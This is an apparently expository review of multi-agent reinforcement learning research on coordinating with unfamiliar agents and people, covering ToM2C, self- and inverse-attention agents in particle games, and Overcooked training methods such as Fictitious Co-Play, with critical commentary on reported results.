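Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine methods on 25 cooperative tasks and found that IPPO was generally weaker than MAPPO. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO scored 49, IPPO 32 and MAA2C, a simpler method, 33. But the simpler methods were sometimes better than both. In a game where four players gather five items of food on a large grid, MAA2C scored 0.95 out of 1, MAPPO 0.70 and IPPO 0.67.

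Recent results are just as mixed. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO beat MAPPO in three of the scenarios, including an ambush. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents allocate resources among several centres, MAPPO finished with an average penalty of 5.7 and IPPO with 17.8. The ranking seems to depend on the task, especially on how much each agent can observe on its own.

All of these are self-play scores, from teams that trained together.

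### Partner models that nobody designed

Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025) observe in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* that most multi-agent methods treat the other agents as part of the environment in this way. But an agent built without a partner model may still learn one if its network has a memory.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for partner modelling in the cooking game Overcooked. They used ordinary PPO to train an agent with a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. Its partners were programs that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could not see these speeds, but it had an extra action for choosing which of the two jobs its partner worked on. Its only training signal was the score.

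Once the agent was trained, the researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple model, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random data, but it became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner. The agent also tended to give new partners the job they were faster at, so it was evidently using information about them as well as storing it. An agent with no memory scored lower, as did an agent with memory that had trained with only one partner.

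An agent that trained with the same varied partners but could not choose the partners' jobs held much less information about their speeds in its memory, presumably because it had less use for that information. This is why the title includes the phrase "only when it matters".

A MAPPO or IPPO agent with a memory could in principle form a partner model in the same way, but ordinary self-play gives it no more incentive to do so than Bob had in the signalling game. The experiment, in which all the partners were programs, was also easier than most real cooperation, since few people would let a program decide their job from moment to moment.

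### ToM2C: predicting what teammates see and want

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built ToM2C, an agent that explicitly models its teammates. The name stands for target-oriented multi-agent communication and cooperation with theory of mind. The agent is meant for tasks in which a team has to divide up targets, such as landmarks to reach or moving objects to watch.

The authors introduce the idea with Alice, Bob and Carol, who want to collect an apple, an orange and a pear as quickly as possible. Bob works out that Alice cannot see the apple from where she stands but Carol can. That helps him to predict which fruit each of them will go for, and he can then choose another. A ToM2C agent goes through similar steps:

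1. **Observe.** An attention network, which gives more weight to some inputs than to others, encodes the targets the agent can see.
2. **Estimate what each teammate sees.** The agent knows every teammate's position and the direction it faces. From these, a network with a memory estimates which targets are in the teammate's view.
3. **Predict each teammate's goals.** A second network combines this estimate with the agent's own view. For every target, it outputs the probability that the teammate will choose it.
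4. **Decide whom to message.** Another network chooses the recipients. The message is the sender's prediction of the recipient's own goals, so Bob would in effect tell Carol, "I think you are going for the apple."
5. **Choose goals.** A planner picks the agent's targets. It takes into account what the agent sees, the messages it has received and, for each target, the highest probability that any teammate will choose it.
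6. **Act.** A lower-level policy, the executor, carries out the plan for several steps, after which the planner chooses again. In the experiments this part was a hand-written rule.

The ToM2C paper shows one episode with four rotating sensors and five targets. Sensor D was following three targets and could no longer keep all of them in view. Sensor A then sent it a message. D predicted that A would follow two of those targets, so it dropped them and concentrated on the third.

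### Where ToM2C's predictions come from

ToM2C's planner and message network learn from the team's reward, with a centralised critic and the same basic algorithm as MAA2C. Its theory-of-mind network is trained to predict which targets each teammate saw and chose. The researchers can record the correct answers because the teammates are also programs.

For one teammate and one target, let p be the predicted probability that the teammate chooses it, and let g be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The error is

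−[ g ln p + (1 − g) ln(1 − p) ]

If the teammate chooses the target, a prediction of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.61. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total error over all teammates and targets.

Training the theory-of-mind network and the planner together can be unstable, because the planner relies on predictions about teammates whose own planners are changing. Wang and colleagues therefore hold the theory-of-mind network fixed for five rounds of reinforcement learning, then update it with the data from those rounds.

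ToM2C also reduces the number of messages agents send. For each agent, it compares the planner's output with and without the messages received. If the difference is very small, it labels those messages unnecessary and trains the network not to send them. With four sensors, this reduced the average number of messages per round from 9.4 to 6.0.

### ToM2C's original results

Wang and colleagues tested ToM2C on two tasks. In one, cooperative navigation, seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks without colliding. The reward was a penalty that grew with the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent. ToM2C scored −0.79 and MAPPO −2.47. The comparison is hard to interpret because ToM2C had a hand-written rule for moving to a chosen landmark, while MAPPO also had to learn how to move. HiT-MAC, which used the same rule and a central coordinator, did slightly better than ToM2C, at −0.61.

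The sensor task is a fairer test because every learning method used the same rule for turning the sensors. The task was to keep five moving targets in view of four sensors, with obstacles in the way. The table gives the average percentage of targets covered.

| Agent | Predicts teammates' goals | Sends messages | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM2C | yes | yes | 75.4% |
| ToM2C without messages | yes | no | 71.6% |
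| ToM2C without the theory-of-mind network | no | yes | 67.7% |
| MAPPO | no | no | 66.9% |
| ToM2C without either | no | no | 38.4% |

A search program with access to the whole scene, which the authors used as a rough upper limit, covered about 80%.

The authors conclude that the theory-of-mind network contributes more than the messages do. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that removing the network also disrupted how agents chose whom to message, so the third row reflects two losses. The last row probably overstates the network's value, because MAPPO, which also has no theory of mind or messages, came within 5 points of the version that only makes predictions.

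The network's predictions were 80% accurate on whether a teammate would choose a given target and 98% accurate on whether the teammate could see it. Random guessing was about 50% accurate on both.

Wang and colleagues also tested what they call "zero-shot transfer" by running agents trained with four sensors and five targets in settings with two to ten of each. Coverage stayed close to that of the search program. But all the sensors ran the same trained policy, so the test varied the number of teammates without introducing unfamiliar ones.

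None of these experiments included people. The messages would be a problem with a human teammate, because they are lists of probabilities that the recipient's planner has learned to use. The network could still predict a person's targets, since after training it needs only the scene and the teammate's position. But it learned from the choices of trained agents. If a person chooses targets for other reasons, nothing corrects the network during play, because teammates' true targets are available only during training.

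### ToM2C*: the version without messages

Strangers who have agreed on nothing beforehand cannot exchange such messages, so Long and colleagues used a modified version, ToM2C*, in their comparison. Its agents do not communicate, so it has no network for choosing message recipients. Each agent predicts the others' goals directly and acts on those predictions, without input from other agents about what it should do.

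In the sensor task, the original agent lost about 4 points of coverage when Wang and colleagues removed its messages. Long and colleagues describe ToM2C* in a single sentence and don't say whether it kept the separate planner and executor, so it may not be quite the same agent. A poor result for ToM2C* would therefore be only weak evidence against the full method.

Their other baselines also differ somewhat from the originals. Each agent has its own network, whereas the original IPPO agents shared one and the original MAPPO agents usually did. The settings list ten passes over each batch for every agent, including MAA2C, which Papoudakis and colleagues define as making only one.

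### The self-attention agent

The games in this comparison take place on a flat square arena. In Spread, three agents try to occupy three landmarks, and each does best when no two choose the same landmark. In other games, wolves chase sheep.

The self-attention agent begins by splitting what it observes into separate items, one for each landmark or other player and one for the edge of the arena. A network trained beforehand turns each item into an arrow that roughly shows the way towards it. (All six agents receive these arrows, so they are not what sets this one apart.) The policy then works in three steps:

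1. It compares the agent's own state with each item and gives the item a weight. A high weight means that the item will have a large influence on the next move.
2. It multiplies the information about each item by its weight and adds up the results.
3. A small network turns this sum into a push in some direction.

Long and colleagues call the items "goals" and treat the weights as the agent's state of mind. If the weights on three landmarks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent will mostly head for the first.

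The attention-based agent assigns weights to the items it observes, including other players, so it can learn to avoid a teammate or run from a wolf. It responds to where other players are but does not estimate their goals. In that respect it is closer to MAPPO, which Long and colleagues used to train it, than to ToM2C. The weights make its behaviour easier to interpret, and the inverse-attention agent depends on this.

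### The inverse-attention agent

ToM2C learns about its teammates by comparing its predictions with what they chose. The inverse-attention agent uses itself as the model for its teammates, assuming that a teammate attends to the same things it would attend to in that position. This agent's training has three phases.

In the first, the researchers train an ordinary self-attention agent for 20 million steps. They record its observations, which include its previous action, and the attention weight on each item. They keep only the most recent tenth of these records because the policy was still poor early in training.

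In the second phase, they use the records, with no further play, to train a separate network that takes an observation and an action and estimates the weights behind them. To estimate what a teammate is attending to, the agent gives this network the teammate's last action and the scene as it looks from the teammate's position.

In the third phase, the agent resumes playing for another 20 million steps. A single added layer combines the agent's own weights with its estimates of the teammates' weights, and the result determines its move. The layer starts with a factor of 1 on the agent's own weights and 0 on everyone else's, so at first the agent behaves exactly as before. Reinforcement learning then adjusts how much the teammates' weights count, and in which direction.

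Here is an invented example from Spread, in which the layer has learned to subtract half of the teammate's weight from the agent's own:

| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teammate's estimated weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half of the teammate's weights | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent's new weights | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The agent was heading for the first landmark, but its teammate seems even more likely to go there, so the agent switches to the second. If the teammate makes the same calculation, its new weights are 0.5, −0.05 and 0.05, and it continues to the first landmark. The two then avoid a clash without exchanging messages.

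A wrong estimate can make things worse. Suppose the teammate is heading for the second landmark, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the agent estimates these correctly, its new weights are 0.55, −0.1 and 0.05, and it keeps heading for the first landmark. If it still estimates 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it switches to the second landmark and gets in the teammate's way, whereas an agent with no partner model would have kept heading for the first.

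Whether an agent should add or subtract its teammates' attention weights depends on the game. Players covering landmarks need to spread out, so subtracting makes sense, but wolves trying to corner a sheep may do better by adding the weights and converging on the same one. The layer can do either because it learns its factors from the reward. In contrast, the method that Benintendi and colleagues tested always trains an agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next.

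### How far the estimates can be trusted

Long and colleagues compared the second-phase network's predictions with a self-attention agent's actual attention weights. The network identified the item with the highest weight almost every time but was less reliable for lower-ranked items. This shows that it can reproduce the attention of the kind of agent it learned from, but not that it can infer what other players attend to. A MAPPO agent has no such weights to compare with, and nobody measured what the human players in the later tests attended to.

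The inverse-attention agent also applies the network only to players of its own type, so it does not model its opponents in games that mix cooperation and competition. A sheep, for example, estimates what other sheep are attending to, but not what the wolves are.

It also needs information about what its teammates can see and what they have just done, which is easy to get in a simulated arena with everything in view. Human teammates complicate this because they steered with four arrow keys, while the trained agents can push in any direction with varying force. Even a person who wanted exactly what the agent would want in the same position would act differently, and the network has to estimate attention from those actions.

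## How did these agents do when paired with strangers and with people?

Long and colleagues tested all six agents with unfamiliar agents and three of them with five people. In both tests, the self-attention and inverse-attention agents scored far more than the rest. It is less clear whether they did so by coordinating, because most of the published scores count only the points an agent earned for itself.

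### The five games

The games run in the multi-agent particle environment, a simple simulator in which players are discs. By default, each team has three players.

| Game | Players | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 3 teammates, 3 landmarks | A player earns 5 points for each step it occupies a landmark |
| Adversary | 3 wolves, 3 faster sheep | A wolf gains 5 for catching a sheep, which loses 5 |
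| Grassland | 3 wolves, 3 sheep, 4 patches of grass | As in Adversary, and a sheep gains 3 for each patch it eats |
| Navigation | 2 fast players, 1 slow one, 3 landmarks | The team earns 5 for each landmark occupied, shared equally |
| Tag | 3 wolves, 3 sheep, 3 obstacles | Every wolf gains 5 for any catch, and every sheep loses 5 |

Spread and Navigation are cooperative games. The authors class Adversary as competitive and Grassland and Tag as mixed, although the wolves in Adversary can help one another corner sheep. Teammates share points in Navigation and Tag, but players score individually in the other three games, which makes the results of those three harder to interpret.

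### Teams drawn from a mixed pool

Long and colleagues trained agents with each method from three random seeds and put all the resulting agents in one pool. In each of 1,000 episodes, they drew players from the pool at random, ran the game for 200 steps and recorded the rewards by method. No agent had played before with agents trained with another method. The table gives the average rewards for six of the eight roles.

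| Game and role | IPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C | ToM2C* | Self-attention | Inverse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.55 | 31.8 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 283.9 | 404.1 |
| Navigation | 230.1 | 251.1 | 279.9 | 249.4 | 328.2 | 498.0 |
| Adversary, wolf | 25.2 | 48.8 | 109.1 | 61.6 | 107.9 | 110.2 |
| Grassland, wolf | 22.6 | 27.9 | 74.3 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 101.2 |
| Grassland, sheep | −86.5 | −84.5 | −70.8 | −61.6 | −10.0 | 28.6 |
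| Tag, wolf | 26.8 | 42.2 | 59.4 | 53.0 | 67.6 | 109.8 |

A player in Spread can earn at most 1,000 points per episode. The inverse-attention agent's score of 404 means it spent about 81 of the 200 steps on a landmark. The self-attention agent spent 57 steps on one, ToM2C* and MAA2C about 10, and MAPPO 6. The IPPO agent was on a landmark for roughly one step in every nine episodes.

Predicting teammates' goals gave ToM2C* no consistent advantage over MAA2C. ToM2C* did better in all three sheep roles, worse in all three wolf roles, and about the same in Spread.

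Long and colleagues considered the four lower-scoring methods similar and, to save computation, used only MAPPO to stand in for them in most later tests. But MAA2C beat MAPPO in all eight roles, and its wolves scored more than twice as much as MAPPO's in Adversary and Grassland. ToM2C* beat MAPPO in seven roles and was nearly level in the eighth. Those tests therefore compare the attention-based agents with one of the weaker alternatives.

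### What a high score in Spread means

Most agents in the pool rarely reached a landmark in Spread. An agent paired with them could score well without coordinating much, because a landmark was nearly always free.

The inverse-attention agent scored less when its teammates were better. It averaged 404 points in the pool of six methods and 380 in a later comparison limited to MAPPO, self-attention and inverse attention. In a team of only inverse-attention agents, each averaged 357. The self-attention agent's score also fell between the first two tests, from 284 to 259. This is probably because capable teammates compete for the same landmarks.

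The last of those three figures comes from an experiment in which Long and colleagues started with three MAPPO agents from different seeds and replaced them one at a time. These are the scores for the whole team:

| Inverse-attention agents in the team | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score in Spread | 149 | 635 | 813 | 1,070 |

The first replacement added 487 points. An inverse-attention agent usually earns about 400 by itself, so it probably earned most of the improvement itself and helped its teammates little. The third replacement added more than the second, and the authors take the overall pattern as a sign that these agents cooperate well with one another. They did not repeat the experiment with self-attention agents, so the result doesn't show how much the attention estimates contributed.

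Navigation provides better evidence of cooperation because teammates share a score. Teams that included an inverse-attention agent averaged 498 points, compared with 328 for self-attention and at most 280 for the other methods. Some of that lead may come from the agent covering its own landmark more reliably, but it cannot come from taking points from teammates.

Tag also has shared scoring, so all the sheep in a team should lose the same number of points. The published results are hard to reconcile with this rule. Inverse-attention sheep averaged −6 points and IPPO sheep −112, even though about three in ten of the teams containing one type should also have contained the other. One good sheep protecting its whole team might explain the gap, but it seems more likely that the researchers recorded each sheep's losses separately.

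### Larger groups and limited vision

The self-attention agent's advantage did not hold everywhere. In a version of Grassland with ten wolves and ten sheep, its sheep had the worst score of all:

| Role, ten against ten | IPPO | MAPPO | MAA2C | ToM2C* | Self-attention | Inverse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | −74.6 | −68.2 | −55.0 | −59.0 | −143.5 | −52.3 |
| Wolf | 49.8 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 120.1 | 132.4 |

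The inverse-attention sheep came first, but only 3 points ahead of MAA2C, and the paper gives no margins of error for this test. It also doesn't explain why the self-attention sheep did so badly. They may have paid too little attention to the nearest wolf because they had many more objects to weigh, but no one tested this.

Long and colleagues also limited how far the agents could see. The arena is 2 units wide, so a radius of 0.5 hides most of it. In Spread, the scores were:

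| Vision | MAPPO | ToM2C* | Self-attention | Inverse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arena | 31.8 | 49.0 | 283.9 | 404.1 |
| Radius 1.5 | 36.0 | 37.0 | 178.0 | 263.5 |
| Radius 1.0 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 78.2 | 111.4 |
| Radius 0.5 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 19.2 | 59.2 |

At the shortest observation radius, the self-attention agent scored well below MAPPO, and the inverse-attention agent led MAPPO by only 6 points. An agent that works by weighing everything around it has little information to use at that radius.

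The inverse-attention agent had the highest score in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the three radii, although the paper describes it as consistently best at all three. The exception was the sheep's role in Grassland at a radius of 1.0, where it scored −20.4 and the self-attention agent scored −2.3. In Navigation at the same radius, the inverse-attention agent beat MAPPO by 2 points, 270 to 268, compared with almost 250 points with full vision.

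### Doubts about the IPPO and MAPPO scores

IPPO's score of 0.55 in Spread suggests that the agent never learned to reach landmarks, or that it stopped functioning in unfamiliar situations. A clash of conventions can hardly explain a score that low, because even an agent that always went to the same landmark would often find it free, especially with teammates that seldom reached one. IPPO also scored only 0.50 to 0.66 in the other versions of the test.

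Other researchers have had no such trouble with IPPO in the standard version of Spread. The score in that version is a penalty based mainly on the distance from each landmark to the nearest player. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), IPPO scored −67.0 and MAPPO −68.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper describes the particle games as easy. Yu and colleagues found that IPPO did slightly worse than MAPPO in two particle games, neither of which was Spread.

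MAA2C's lead over MAPPO in the mixed pool is also unusual. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that MAPPO did better in Spread, scoring −971 to MAA2C's −1,190 with four players and −1,910 to −2,313 with five.

These benchmarks used teams that had trained together, so they don't directly contradict the mixed-pool results. MAPPO could be better with familiar partners and worse with strangers. Long and colleagues don't report how well their MAPPO and IPPO agents played with their own training partners, so readers can't tell whether an agent coordinates badly with strangers or plays badly with everyone.

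MAPPO's results with limited vision make poor training a more likely explanation. Its Spread score rose steadily from 32 to 53 as the agents saw less. Weaker competition for landmarks may explain some of that rise, but an agent with a full view could ignore distant objects, so the extra information seems to have made MAPPO harder to train.

The researchers gave all six methods the same learning rate and the same number of passes over each batch. This keeps the comparison simple, but it can favour methods that suit those settings. The large gap between the attention-based agents and MAPPO is therefore weak evidence that standard methods cannot coordinate with strangers in these games.

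### The test with people

Five people, four men and one woman aged 21 to 28, took part in the human test in return for free food. Long and colleagues had each of them play five roles: a player in Spread, and a wolf and a sheep in both Adversary and Grassland. In every role, they played five 100-step episodes with MAPPO teammates, five with self-attention teammates and five with inverse-attention teammates. Each person played 75 episodes, and the group played 25 for each combination of role and teammate type. Nobody told the participants which type they were playing with. The opponents were always MAPPO agents.

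IPPO, MAA2C and ToM2C* did not take part, so the study provides no evidence about how they play with people. (IPPO agents have played with people in the cooking game Overcooked.)

The first three results columns show the artificial teammates' average rewards, and the last shows the participants' own average across all three types of teammate.

| Role | MAPPO | Self-attention | Inverse attention | People |
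|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 16.8 ± 13.8 | 272.0 ± 30.4 | 332.3 ± 17.1 | 115.9 ± 55.9 |
| Adversary, wolf | 81.5 ± 38.4 | 197.4 ± 25.9 | 286.9 ± 22.2 | 188.4 ± 74.9 |
| Adversary, sheep | −48.8 ± 24.1 | −8.0 ± 3.5 | −0.8 ± 1.2 | −15.3 ± 10.5 |
| Grassland, wolf | 49.3 ± 20.4 | 197.9 ± 12.8 | 185.7 ± 30.5 | 132.9 ± 51.8 |
| Grassland, sheep | −20.8 ± 14.0 | 9.8 ± 8.7 | 20.3 ± 2.3 | −30.5 ± 32.2 |

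The inverse-attention agent scored highest in four roles, and the self-attention agent scored highest as the Grassland wolf. The paper doesn't define the ± figures. If they are standard deviations across the five participants, the inverse-attention agent's 60-point lead over self-attention in Spread is about four standard errors, while its 12-point deficit as a Grassland wolf is less than one. In that case, chance could easily explain the Grassland wolf result, but not the lead in Spread or the much larger gaps between MAPPO and both attention-based agents.

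This calculation covers only variation among the participants. The researchers picked one set of agents for each game and used it with everyone, so the results could depend on which training runs they picked. They also don't mention varying the order in which people met the three types. For comparison, the 114 participants in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), a study of Overcooked, met their partners in random order.

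The scores are not comparable with those from the mixed pool, even after allowing for the shorter episodes, because MAPPO sheep are poor at escaping and all the wolves had easy targets. In Spread, which has no opponents, the inverse-attention agents were on a landmark 66% of the time in the human test, compared with 40% in the mixed pool and 36% in teams of their own kind. The paper does not explain this difference.

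### Did the agents help the people they played with?

Long and colleagues conclude that inverse-attention agents cooperate better with people. The table doesn't support this conclusion because it gives only one pooled human score for each role, not a separate score for each type of teammate.

An invented example for Spread shows why this matters. Suppose people averaged 117 points with MAPPO teammates, 180 with self-attention teammates and 50 with inverse-attention teammates. Their overall average would be 116, the same as the published figure. If each person played with two agents, the average team scores would be:

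| Teammates | Points per agent (published) | Person's points (invented) | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 17 | 117 | 151 |
| Self-attention | 272 | 180 | 724 |
| Inverse attention | 332 | 50 | 714 |

In this example, self-attention agents would be better partners for the person and slightly better for the team, although the inverse-attention agents earned more for themselves. The true figures could equally show that people did best with inverse-attention teammates, because the published table is consistent with either result.

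The artificial teammates could also have done well by coordinating with each other. A participant in a three-player team presumably played with two agents of the same type, but the paper doesn't say whether those two had trained together. If they had, each could have taken its usual landmark and left the third to the person.

The comparison between people and agents is also uneven because the participants used arrow keys, which gave them coarser control than the agents had. Both attention-based agents outscored the participants, but the participants outscored MAPPO in every role except the Grassland sheep.

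### How much the attention estimates contributed

The self-attention agent does not model its teammates' attention, so comparing it with the inverse-attention agent helps to separate the value of that model from the value of attention itself. In the mixed-pool version of Spread, MAPPO scored 31.8, self-attention 283.9 and inverse attention 404.1. Self-attention alone therefore accounted for 252.1 of the 372.3 points gained over MAPPO, or about 68%. With people, the scores were 16.8, 272.0 and 332.3 respectively, and self-attention alone accounted for about 81% of the gain.

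The same calculation for the other roles shows no consistent difference between playing with agents and playing with people:

| Role | Self-attention's share, with agents | Self-attention's share, with people |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 68% | 81% |
| Adversary, wolf | 96% | 56% |
| Adversary, sheep | 94% | 85% |
| Grassland, wolf | 90% | 109% |
| Grassland, sheep | 66% | 74% |

In most of these roles, self-attention, which doesn't estimate what teammates are attending to, accounted for at least two thirds of the gain. Its share exceeds 100% for Grassland wolves because self-attention scored higher than inverse attention. The share was much smaller in Navigation (31%) and for wolves in Tag (38%). Estimating teammates' attention may be more useful when players share their points, but the human test didn't include Navigation or Tag.

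Even the remaining gain may not come from the attention estimates. The inverse-attention agent receives each teammate's last action and last observation, while the self-attention agent sees only its teammates' current positions. Those positions don't show which way a teammate is heading, but the teammate's last action gives a good indication. A fair test would give a self-attention agent the same extra information, and Long and colleagues did not include one.

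The researchers did rule out the learned arrows as the only reason for the inverse-attention agent's lead. When they replaced the arrows with plain relative positions, the agent's score in Spread fell from 404 to 349, but it still beat the self-attention agent, which kept its arrows and scored 254.

There is also no direct evidence that the agent can tell what people are attending to, because the researchers checked its estimates only on a self-attention agent. They could have roughly checked its estimates for people by tracking participants' eyes or asking which landmark they were aiming for.

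### The claim of human-like behaviour

According to the abstract, inverse-attention agents also "better emulate human behaviors" than the other agents, but Long and colleagues report no measurement of this. They published no comparison of the paths people and agents took, or of their choices in the same situation, and they did not give participants a questionnaire about which teammates seemed human. The paper's example screenshots show only agents.

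The scores are the only figures that compare people with agents, and they don't support the claim. The inverse-attention agent came closest to the human score in only one role, the Grassland wolf. Self-attention came closest in both Adversary roles, and MAPPO in Spread and as a Grassland sheep. Even similar scores would be weak evidence, since two players can earn the same number of points in different ways.

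### Other tests with people

People have also played against independently trained agents in a modified particle game. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three predators to catch a single prey that could accelerate faster than them. As in IPPO, each predator treated the others as part of the environment, but it learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. None had a component for modelling other players.

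When all the predators were rewarded for any catch, some chased the prey while others blocked its escape. Ten men then controlled the prey with a joystick and played 50 episodes in each of five conditions. Two predators caught the human-controlled prey more often than one did, and three caught it more often than two, as with artificial prey.

The human players created unfamiliar situations for the predators, whose internal activity looked quite different in games against people than in games against artificial prey. A lone predator occasionally behaved oddly, for example by staying in one place, but predators in groups rarely did.

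This experiment shows that teams of independent learners can keep working together when an unfamiliar person joins as an opponent. The predators still had their usual teammates, so the experiment does not show whether they could work with a person on their own side. It also provides little evidence about IPPO, because the agents used a different learning method.

No one appears to have published a human test of ToM2C, with or without its messages, or an independent repetition of the human test of inverse attention. A more recent system with a theory-of-mind component, *DPMT* (2025), has played with people, but it was compared with agents based on language models. In one experiment, the participants also had to follow a fixed strategy, which makes them easier to predict than people who play as they like.

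## In the cooking game Overcooked, which training methods produce good partners for people?

Overcooked is the standard game for testing trained agents with people. Unlike in Spread, an agent cannot do well at its partner's expense, because both cooks receive the same points. But a fast agent can still do most of the cooking alone. In human tests, agents trained by self-play in a single kitchen have generally scored lower than agents trained with varied partners or in varied kitchens. In the most recent test, an agent trained with both did best.

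### The game and its five kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted the game from a commercial video game. Two cooks move around a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for it to cook, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, and it can carry only one thing at a time. (Some later versions use tomatoes.)

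Most studies use the same five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Arrangement | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with one pot | How to avoid bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms sharing two pots, one room close to the serving counter and the other close to the onions | Who should do which job, though each can make soup alone |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop around a counter | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
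| Forced Coordination | Onions and plates in one room, pots and serving counter in the other | How to pass things across, since neither can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a long counter | Whether to carry onions around the loop or pass them over the counter |

### Practising with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play agents to do badly with people because such agents learn to rely on a partner as good as themselves. In one of their examples, an agent picks a plan that earns 8 points if its partner plays perfectly. The partner makes a mistake, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

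To give an agent experience of human play, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to copy the players. One network served as the agent's practice partner, and the other stood in for a human in tests. The agent learned by PPO, at first in self-play and then increasingly with the practice partner. The researchers compared it with a self-play agent and with agents from population-based training, in which a small group of agents learn together and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst.

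When paired with the human proxy, the self-play agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and the agent trained with the human model did much better than they did. The researchers then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent, with about 20 people per type. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better alternative in the other two. Its overall lead over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

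The lead was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt and the proxy does not. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to stand somewhere else, but other habits were harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

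The human model may have helped because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, and so exposed the agent to a wider range of situations, rather than because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also have widened the agents' experience but did not solve the problem. They still suggested testing it by training agents through self-play on arbitrary kitchens, which might force them to learn more general ways of coordinating and so work better with people.

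### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording human games is slow and expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, a team at DeepMind used a population of artificial practice partners instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

1. **Make the partners.** Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing only the random seed. Save three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent.
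2. **Train the cooperator.** Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as much as possible with partners drawn at random.

The second stage maximises E_p[ J(π, p) ], where J(π, p) is the average return when agent π plays with partner p. Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, and the unfinished versions stand in for less skilled people. Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt.

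The unfinished versions turned out to be essential. This table gives the average number of soups delivered in a 540-step game, with and without them in the population:

| Test partner | All three versions | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of seeds mattered less. With the human proxy, 4 seeds already gave an average of 8.4 soups, and increasing the number from 32 to 128 raised the average only from 10.6 to 10.8.

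The human test had 114 participants, recruited online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a random sequence of partners. After every second game, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents for each soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which is between three and four soups per game.

People delivered more soups with FCP than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model of people (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred FCP to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a model of people was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). That agent did better than the self-play agent, as it had in the earlier study.

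The agents' movements help explain the scores. FCP used its favourite pot about 55% of the time, and people split their use similarly, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. People also stood still much more than trained agents do. A self-play agent has rarely trained with a partner like that, but FCP had trained with partners that could barely play.

The small amount of human data makes FCP's win over the agent trained with it less decisive. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* describes only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which went into the test proxy, compared with about 16 in the study by Carroll and colleagues. More games might have produced a better human model, and therefore a better partner.

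The population also leaves out anyone who is not trying to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so all the self-play partners learn to cook onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils the plan. Adding partners trained from more seeds would not help, because they would all learn to make onion soup.

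### Choosing better practice partners

Later methods try to make the population of practice partners more useful. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces MEP, which rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another. The final agent then spends more time with some partners than others, and these priorities change as it learns.

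Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent can raise its average score across a population while still failing with particular members. Their method, COLE, estimates how well each member works with the others and gives the learning agent more practice with the ones that cooperate badly. In their chosen version, a quarter of the practice is self-play, because without it the agent did worse with skilled partners.

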